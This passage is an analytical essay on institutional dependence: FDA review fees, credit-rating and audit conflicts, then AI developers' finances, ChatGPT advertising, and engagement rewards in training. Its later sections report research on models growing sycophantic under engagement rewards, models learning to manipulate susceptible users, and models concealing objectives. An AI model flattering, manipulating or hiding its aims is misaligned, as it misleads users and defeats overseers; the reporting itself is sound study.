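The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the country. After years of complaints from critics that it took too long, Congress allowed it in 1992 to charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Since 1997 the deadlines have been six months for the most urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend that year on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

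Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe. In the first version of the study, 14% of these drugs later needed a severe warning or came off the market, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA then pointed out mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency's records had errors too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, or roughly 13 drugs and 11 drugs. With numbers this small, a few mistakes could change the comparison a good deal.

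Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using a longer period and more measures of safety. They found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggested that reviewers run short of time in the last stage, when they decide what a drug's label should say and how to manage its risks. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and can cost the agency money, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

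Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the critics had a stake in the answer. Carpenter's team had support from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, which has sponsored much of the research on institutional corruption. Neither side's funding can resolve the disagreement, which is about which drugs to count and which differences to adjust for.

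A rival explanation, unrelated to industry money, is that officials try to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a period. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) propose this in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before big holidays. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe and East Asia, when an even spread would give about 8%. In East Asia, approvals also rose in the week before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening events and death, even after adjustment for the type of disease and other characteristics. None of the regulators has a formal year-end quota, and official deadlines run from the date of each application, so they would not produce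 a rush at the end of December.

These results are correlations too, and they don't rule out an additional effect from the formal deadlines. But they suggest that rushing can do damage no matter who funds the regulator. A regulator funded entirely by taxes could set itself the same deadlines and make the same mistakes. In that case the industry's money would matter only because the deadlines came with it. Carpenter and colleagues presented the deadlines more as a way for elected politicians to control an agency than as a way for companies to control it.

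### Whether this makes medicine institutionally corrupt

Donald Light, Joel Lexchin and Jonathan Darrow have argued that it does, as has Marc Rodwin. Lexchin also co-wrote the Cochrane review. Their argument rests on the combined effect of three lawful practices. Companies pay for the research, court the doctors who read it and fund the agency that judges it. Light and his co-authors also hold that the fees introduced in 1992 made drug companies the FDA's main clients, although the agency is supposed to serve patients.

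One answer to them is that Congress wrote the fees and deadlines into law, and that patient groups as well as companies had wanted faster reviews. Newhouse's rule allows a principal to change an institution's purpose, and the public's representatives may have done so by accepting a bit more risk in exchange for speed. Quick approval also helps people who would otherwise have died waiting, and none of the studies of deadlines counts them. Cohen and colleagues conceded that if regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed review might do more good than harm. Light and his co-authors can reply that the industry influenced Congress as well, but then their accusation is against Congress rather than the FDA.

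The case for institutional corruption is stronger for drug research than for the FDA. People agree that a trial should find out whether a drug works, and the association between sponsorship and favourable findings appears across dozens of papers. At the FDA, people dispute both the size of the effect and the proper balance between speed and caution. The companies' hold over the agency is also indirect, since a single company can't punish it by withholding a fee that the law requires. The FDA has to worry instead about Congress, which must renew the fee programme every five years.

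### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for ratings, but now the borrowers who issue the bonds mostly do. Moody's made this change in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. The four-year gap created a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers could not have arranged themselves.

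Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

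The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. In the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues reported that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with greater conflicts of interest, which they measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

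That pattern is the best reason to read the result as causal. S&P chose when to switch, and it might have changed its methods or staff at about the same time, but a general change of approach would probably have raised other ratings too. The study is limited because it covers only one agency's decision, made half a century ago. It also measures whether ratings went up, not whether they became less accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before.

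Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to game the information they supplied or pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. This limits the damage, at least when the buyers are professionals. The finding is a correlation, and firms that stay with one agency may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

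Rating agencies may favor their owners as well as their customers. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more generous ratings than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider when the investment was larger or had been held longer. This is again a correlation, but the comparison with S&P rules out the simplest explanation, that the two investors just picked sound companies.

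Making investors pay for ratings does not necessarily solve the problem. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them buy a riskier and more profitable bond without holding the extra capital. These investors, like the borrower, then want a high rating. On this account, regulation creates the demand for inflated ratings, and the agency gives its paying customers the ratings they want.

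Defenders of the present system think that critics exaggerate the harm. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, acknowledged the potential conflict of interest but argued that ratings paid for by issuers are still stronger and less biased than the alternatives. It noted that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings had lower default rates over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the ratings were accurate, because raising every rating by one grade would leave the order unchanged.

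### How auditors' judgement bends

None of these studies can show what the person making the judgement was thinking. A rating analyst might inflate a grade knowingly, or might honestly come to see the borrower's point of view. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that honest error is much more common in auditing than deliberate distortion. They used the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals gradually slant their conclusions under pressures they don't notice building up.

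Their theory starts from how people handle evidence. Someone with a stake in a conclusion gives more attention to facts that support it and looks harder for flaws in those that don't. Auditors are especially prone to this bias because they review figures the client has proposed, and going along with someone else's doubtful figure is easier than inventing one. They also have to justify each decision to the client and to their own bosses, and they know what both would like to hear.

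Small concessions can then lead an auditor from lawful dependence to fraud without her ever deciding to become dishonest. Moore and colleagues imagined an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client breaks the rules slightly, and she says nothing because objecting would mean admitting she was wrong the year before. In the third year she approves accounts that plainly break the rules and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are covering it up together. They offered this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

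Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

If Moore and colleagues are right, investigators who look for an admission of bias will usually find nothing. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission was considering limits on the consulting work that audit firms sold to the companies they audited. Such non-audit services had grown to 66% of the large firms' revenue by 1999. The commissioners wanted an email or memo that proved deliberate bias, and the industry replied that nobody had produced a single audit tainted by consulting. Moore and colleagues compared this to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer. The analogy is fair, but if no single case can refute their theory, they need to support it with comparisons between groups, as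 researchers did for smoking.

The evidence from real audits is mixed. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that researchers disagree about whether large consulting fees do. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before anyone reformed the system. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform, which does not resolve Nelson's objection about the data.

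Experiments offer clearer evidence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm in the United States five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21% of the time. This gap appeared even though the cases were hypothetical, no money depended on the answers and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". All the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction, so they had good reason to be careful.

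The effect is causal but modest. The theory predicted that auditors would be less willing to accept the company's figure if they worked out their own before seeing it, but the order made no difference. There was also no neutral group, so some of the gap could come from auditors being too strict when they work for a nervous investor.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues asked 112 members of the public to play buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of an invented company. After advising their clients, the advisers estimated the company's value in a report that only the experimenter saw. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $0.1 million, but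 their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation. Advisers who were lying to please a client would have given their honest estimate once they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

How the advisers were paid had no significant effect on these private estimates. Advisers on a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing by favouring their client. With only 56 advisers divided among three kinds of payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a theory that puts money at the centre does not easily explain the result. It may be consistent with the S&P study if money determines whom a firm works for, and working for a client is then the main thing that biases an individual's judgement. If so, a salaried employee with no bonus could be affected as much as a partner.

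### Four recurring steps

The same pattern appears in Congress, medicine and finance. An institution depends on one supplier, or a small group with similar interests, for a resource it needs to do its job. People in the institution make decisions that the rules leave partly open. When they favor the supplier, the harm shows up late or falls on people who can't trace it, so nothing corrects the habit.

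| Field | Resource | Supplier | Room for judgement | Why harm is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Campaign money | A small group of donors | Whom to meet | People who get no meeting don't know who did |
| Drug trials | Research funding | The product's maker | What to compare and how to describe the results | A weak drug may still help some patients |
| Drug approval | Fees for reviews | Drug companies, under a law Congress must renew | How long to deliberate and what warnings to require | Safety problems may take years to appear |
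| Credit ratings | Fees for ratings | The borrower | How to grade a doubtful bond | Most bonds are repaid, even risky ones |
| Auditing | Fees for audits and consulting | The client's managers | Whether an estimate is acceptable | Bad accounts may stay hidden until the company fails |

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The S&P study is the best test of the supplier's influence, because the payer changed while the bonds and the rival agency stayed the same. The evidence that discretion matters is less conclusive. Donors had an advantage when they asked for meetings, which congressional offices are free to refuse, and researchers found no advantage when donors asked for public records, but these were separate experiments at different levels of government. The claim about weak feedback rests mostly on argument. Carpenter's team and Moore's both pointed out that a missed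 deadline or an angry client has immediate consequences, while the penalty for a bad decision is distant and uncertain, but neither team tested what happens when the penalty comes sooner.

The sequence does not amount to corruption by itself, either. A caterer who cooks mainly for one office building, and never hears how her salty food affects anyone's health, also fits it, but like Newhouse's bakery she has no purpose she is bound to serve. Auditors and rating agencies differ because others rely on their judgement on the understanding that the client did not shape it.

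## What AI developers depend on for money and computing power

AI developers also need things that others can withhold, chiefly money and computing power. The auditor with one large client had to please only that client, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on several groups that want different things from them. An investor may care a great deal about when a model is released and not at all about how it talks to lonely people. It therefore helps to ask what each group could withhold and which decisions that would affect.

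| Who | What they supply | What they could withhold | Decisions they could most easily affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Capital | More capital, or their demand for the shares | How fast to grow and when to release |
| Cloud and chip companies | Computing power, often capital too | Capacity or later instalments | The size and timing of training runs |
| Staff | Scarce skills | Their labour | Who runs the company and whether it slows down |
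| Subscribers | Monthly fees | The next payment | How the model talks to people |
| Business customers | Fees, often for each use | Contracts | Reliability, usage limits and release dates |
| Advertisers | Fees for ads | Their budgets | How often people use the free product, and for how long |

### Revenue, losses and cash

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. It took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In December, Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although the company says it is "rapidly growing". Until its revenue covers its spending,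 OpenAI needs investors to keep providing money, which they are more likely to do if they expect growth.

Anthropic's accounts look worse at first sight. Ortutay and Condon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue in the same months was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*. But most of the loss did not involve paying anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, explained that the company's rising value had forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. In the third quarter it earned $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. (The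 two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI's $50 billion figure does not, as Axios reported in October.)

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, by Mowshowitz's count. The offering then raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

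These sums matter because money can reduce a company's dependence as well as increase it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on staff pay. A board that has never budgeted for a delay will find it hard to order one. Anthropic does well on this test in the short run, since its cash before the offering was nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue.

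Anthropic's position is weaker over a longer period. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors cover the difference. If a safety reviewer asks for a delay in 2028, the delay may therefore make it harder to pay for computing power that the company agreed to buy in 2026, before there was a dangerous model to discuss.

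### Suppliers who own shares

Some of the companies that sell computing power to AI developers also own part of them. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a marketplace for investors. Google also has a large stake, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have invested. Augment compiled these figures from public records, so they are less reliable than a company's own accounts.

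A supplier that also owns shares in an AI developer can apply pressure in two ways. It can slow deliveries, which would hurt because computing power is hard to secure. Ortutay and Condon report that Anthropic's filing lists this difficulty as a risk. The supplier can also hold back an instalment of its investment, though much depends on the milestones for payment. If one were a revenue target, a developer that postponed a model could also delay its funding.

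Anthropic has a class of shares without voting rights, held mainly by what it calls "strategic business partners". This keeps suppliers from electing directors, but Thompson's test is about access, and a company that depends on a few suppliers for its computers will presumably give them access.

Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the two companies' recent gains in AI profits came from marking up the value of their stakes in Anthropic, so either would lose a lot by cutting off its supply of chips. Going public should loosen their hold further, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* noted, because Anthropic can now raise money from many more people, though it now also has to consider its share price.

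### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They argue that this can happen even if shareholders aren't greedy. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because he plans to make it dirty and more profitable. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but she counts the harm only to the extent that she feels responsible for it, which depends on whether her decision could change the outcome.

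With invented numbers, suppose a shareholder would give up $10,000 rather than be responsible for the harm a takeover would do, and the bidder offers her $500 more than her shares are worth. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, avoiding that chance is worth only 10 cents to her, so she sells. The other shareholders can reason the same way, so the bidder may win even if most of them wanted him to lose.

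Directors who want to stay in charge anticipate a takeover and make the profitable changes themselves. Many also believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, a belief Hart and Zingales considered mistaken. A company can therefore drift towards putting profit first even when no one is bidding for it.

The standard protection is to take power away from shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tried it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it later sold stakes in for-profit subsidiaries, it advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to a hundred times the investment. The cap was so loose that Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion, could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching it. Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

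The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people. They had limited the power of ordinary shareholders but given large stakes in future profits to their staff and suppliers, whom the article calls "superstakeholders". These groups have the same reason as any shareholder to want profit. Unlike a small shareholder, they can also put pressure on the company by threatening to withdraw their work or computing power, which it cannot easily replace.

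The main evidence for this comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier. The board took Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

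The directors had the legal power to act, but the people they depended on made that power useless. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that money was the motive. Employees might have thought the board had made a mistake or explained itself badly, and they would have been just as hard to replace if they had owned no shares.

Both companies were private when the article appeared. Anthropic is now closer to the listed company that Hart and Zingales had in mind, but its founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A hostile bidder therefore cannot gain control by buying shares from thousands of small investors. If Anthropic drifts, the cause is more likely to come from inside the company.

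NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely not spread evenly. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, which leaves most of their wealth tied to the share price. Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Ortutay, but a founder who plans to donate the money still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

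Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, described to NPR how this could affect safety. If the company delays a model by a couple of months for extra tests, its share price may fall and investors may press it to reverse the decision. If the trust insists on the delay, founders and employees could ally against the trust, because all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it, though nobody has tried to.

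Amoral drift differs from institutional corruption. A public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with those of others, so shareholders' influence is proper up to a point, and a company might drop a social commitment openly, after an honest debate. Because staff own shares, personal gain is also mixed with institutional gain. If an engineer hurried a release to protect her own fortune, Thompson would treat that as partly an ordinary conflict of interest.

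### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must list the risks to its business. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's list fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to keep it under control. The company's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because some models have become better at concealing their objectives.

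According to the filing, risk assessments may lead Anthropic to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. This disclosure gives directors some protection if they put safety ahead of profit. Shareholders who bought after reading it are in a weak position to complain about a delay, and directors who read it have little reason to believe that the law requires them to put profit first. Google offered less protection in 2004, when it put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus without any binding duty to follow it.

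Mowshowitz was less impressed by the filing, which he thought played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. As he reads it, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued in September that the industry should slow down, but Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and would otherwise slow down only if they did too.

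Amodei responded, on the day the shares began trading, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business or political pressure. He said that the money from the offering made this easier. He may be right, given the company's cash, but he gave no way to measure whether Anthropic keeps the promise. Ortutay pointed out that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Kreps added that people in Silicon Valley who really think their work is good for humanity might not ask the right questions about it.

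### Customers who pay for the model

Anthropic refused to let a powerful customer, the US government, use its models for any lawful purpose, a term that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan noted that, according to the filing, Anthropic could face lasting costs because other customers may delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra contract protections.

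This is good evidence that a customer's threat to leave does not always work. But Anthropic had plenty of other income, and the refusal suited the reputation it had built. Harder cases would involve a customer who quietly asks for something less alarming, such as an earlier release date. Sharma describes a launch for which the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity, while the safety team wants more tests. Those commitments put pressure on the company to launch even if no customer threatens to leave.

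Ordinary subscribers have no such meetings with management, and each can withhold only a small monthly fee, but together they are powerful because they can leave so easily. Kreps told Ortutay that developers have become much more careful about dangerous questions, and wondered whether developers would reconsider as they compete with open Chinese models that will probably tell people whatever they want.

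Dependence on subscribers may still be appropriate for a developer. Dependence corruption, in Lessig's sense, is reliance on the wrong people, and a chatbot is meant to serve its users. If they stop paying because its answers are bad, the company learns that it needs to improve them. But cancellations are a useful signal of quality only if users can tell good answers from merely pleasant ones.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

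OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. The ads would be shown to adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription, but not to people on more expensive plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, the company said that ads would let more people use the product without paying or with fewer limits.

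OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately from them, with a label. Advertisers would not see conversations or be able to buy users' data, although the subject of a conversation could determine which ad appeared. Ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The company added that it did not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

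Even if OpenAI fully keeps its promise about answers, the ads could still change what the company wants from a conversation. Each message becomes another chance to show an ad, so revenue rises when people return more often and stay longer. Without any advertiser changing an answer, this would put pressure on the company's decisions about how warm the model is, whether it ends with another question, and how broadly to define a sensitive topic.

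Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned when the test began in February. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they thought it wasn't being used to sell them anything. Hitzig warned that advertising based on this record could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not think ads were wrong in themselves, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

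Second, she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules. Facebook had once promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but gradually abandoned these promises as it came to rely on advertising. She added that OpenAI was reportedly already optimising for daily active users, for which it had set a growth target in its internal "Code Orange" memo in 2025.

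Hitzig knew OpenAI from the inside, but she made a prediction and gave no evidence that an ad had changed an answer. The comparison with Facebook is also imperfect. OpenAI earns money from subscribers and businesses, so advertisers have less influence over it than they had over Facebook. But a company that loses more than it earns each quarter will find it hard not to pursue a growing source of income.

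Her argument fits Thompson's test better than most complaints about AI companies do. OpenAI has stated a rule, its need for revenue gives it a constant reason to weaken that rule, and it alone decides how to interpret it. Thompson could call those conditions corrupting before any bad answer appeared, but he would first need to know who inside OpenAI can enforce the rule and whether that person's budget or bonus depends on ad sales.

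OpenAI expanded its advertising in October 2026. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an independent analysis published that month by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examined on a large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Outsiders need such data to judge whether the ads reach people who are easy to exploit, which is a separate question from whether the ads alter ChatGPT's answers.

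Researchers could use ChatGPT's pricing to study how advertising affects its answers, much as S&P's change of payer allowed them to study credit ratings, because the same company now serves some people with ads and others without. They could put identical questions to both versions and compare how often each recommends a purchase or encourages the user to keep talking. They would also need answers from before the ads began, since different plans may use different models. Even then, they could miss the effect Hitzig feared most, because if the desire for more engagement changed a model that everyone uses, both sets of answers would shift together.

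The case for ads is that they fund a service for people who can't afford subscriptions. A charity could give away the same service, but it would need a donor, who would have interests of their own. Revenue also pays for safety research, and Amodei has argued that careful developers need to show that they can "succeed commercially". Hitzig rejected the choice between running ads and excluding people who can't pay, and proposed, among other things, that business customers subsidise free users. But that would make OpenAI more dependent on those customers.

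### Which payers pull furthest from users' interests

Suppose a man with credit-card debt asks a chatbot whether he should take out a new loan, and the right answer is no. If he pays a monthly subscription, the developer receives the same fee whatever the chatbot says, and a short reply costs the developer less than a long one. The developer's only reason to make the answer less honest is that he may cancel if he dislikes it.

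When a bank buys a model to run the chatbot on its website, the bank pays for the model but visitors use it. The bank wants to lend to them, and the developer wants to keep the bank as a customer. Much business use doesn't have this difference between the buyer's interests and the user's. A software firm that buys a coding assistant and the engineers who use it both want the code to work, and they will find out fairly soon if it doesn't. But a developer that charges by usage still earns more when the model's answers are longer than necessary.

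If a man asks a chatbot with ads whether to take out a loan, a lender might pay to appear under the answer. A plain "no" would then be worth less to the developer than a long discussion of interest rates. The man isn't the paying customer, so he gets no bill that would prompt him to ask whether the service is worth it. He would also find it hard to notice if the model gradually became more likely to prolong conversations. Advertising therefore probably pulls developers furthest from users' interests, and sales to businesses that use the product themselves probably pull them least, with subscriptions in between. A chatbot that a bank runs for its own customers is closer to advertising, because its users aren't the paying customers either. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers brings its interests closer to those of its users, if it holds.

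The order may be different for everyone else. An advertiser gains little from a model that can find flaws in computer networks or help direct a weapon, and has its own reputation to protect. Businesses and governments pay for powerful capabilities and may want them early, with few limits on their use. Mass surveillance would have harmed people who, unlike the Department of War, were not customers.

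## How commercial signals enter a training objective

Commercial interests usually affect a model through its developer, because a subscriber who might cancel or a lender who wants longer conversations about loans cannot change the model's parameters directly. During training, the developer may reward answers that users respond to well, and afterwards it may release whichever finished version keeps more people coming back.

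### Users' reactions as rewards

Meta has tried the first route with heart emojis. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to an answer they like, and do so for about one answer in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart.

The researchers compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and chose hearts partly because they correlated most strongly with new users staying. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations don't establish that hearts cause retention, since contented people may both give hearts and come back. But the choice of hearts shows how a commercial goal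 can shape an objective without appearing in it, because retention helped decide which reward to use even though no reward in the experiment measured it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

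The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model also began ending answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts because people often use one to close a conversation. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users seldom like being refused. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores.

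OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had already found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate susceptible users.

### Choosing which version to release

A developer can keep every measure of engagement out of its rewards and still end up with a more engaging model if it uses A/B tests to choose which model to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it trains two candidates for each release, and that each is equally likely, by chance, to be slightly more or slightly less flattering than the current model. Half the time, one candidate is more flattering and the other is less. In those cases, the more flattering one wins the A/B test 60% of the time because a few more users come back to it.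 Overall, the developer releases a more flattering model 55% of the time instead of 50%.

Over 50 releases, flattery would rise by five steps on average, although nobody had asked for it. This effect is weak, because chance alone would typically move the model about seven steps in either direction over the same period. An A/B test produces one result for a whole model, whereas Han and colleagues' training adjusted the model about 10,000 times. The second route matters more when a company tests many candidates or releases updates often.

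Han and colleagues' data suggest that models can differ in how much users like them even when nobody trained them for engagement. Ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none directly trained to earn hearts from users, received them at different rates. A reward model's scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts predicted these differences very well (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers proposed using the scores, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less. They warned that the scores alone would mainly capture a positive tone.

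Another group at Meta used both routes in one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes. It ended up using the predictions for continued conversation and thumbs-up to pick training examples.

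The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new model. Seven of the eight models tested after the public launch raised both of the team's measures of engagement, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. The characters also became better at following their creators' instructions, with the success rate rising from 59.2% to 84.8%, so some of the extra engagement may reflect a better product. An A/B test cannot show whether people used a model more because it was more useful or because it was more flattering, since both raise use.

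### How training amplifies a small preference

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes it worse. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution is

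π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z_x(β).

Here x is a prompt and y is a possible answer. The model gives that answer with probability π_base(y | x) before this stage of training and π_β(y | x) afterwards. The reward r(x, y) is the answer's score, e is the constant 2.718…, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Training reweights the answers the model could already give, and dividing by Z_x(β) makes their new probabilities add up to 1. Z_x(β) is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers to x.

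Now let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the probability of agreement is

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z_x(β).

Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers have a larger weight e^(βr), on average, than the others. Because Z_x(β) is always positive, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the covariance is positive. Average sycophancy over a set of prompts rises exactly when the average of the whole expression is positive.

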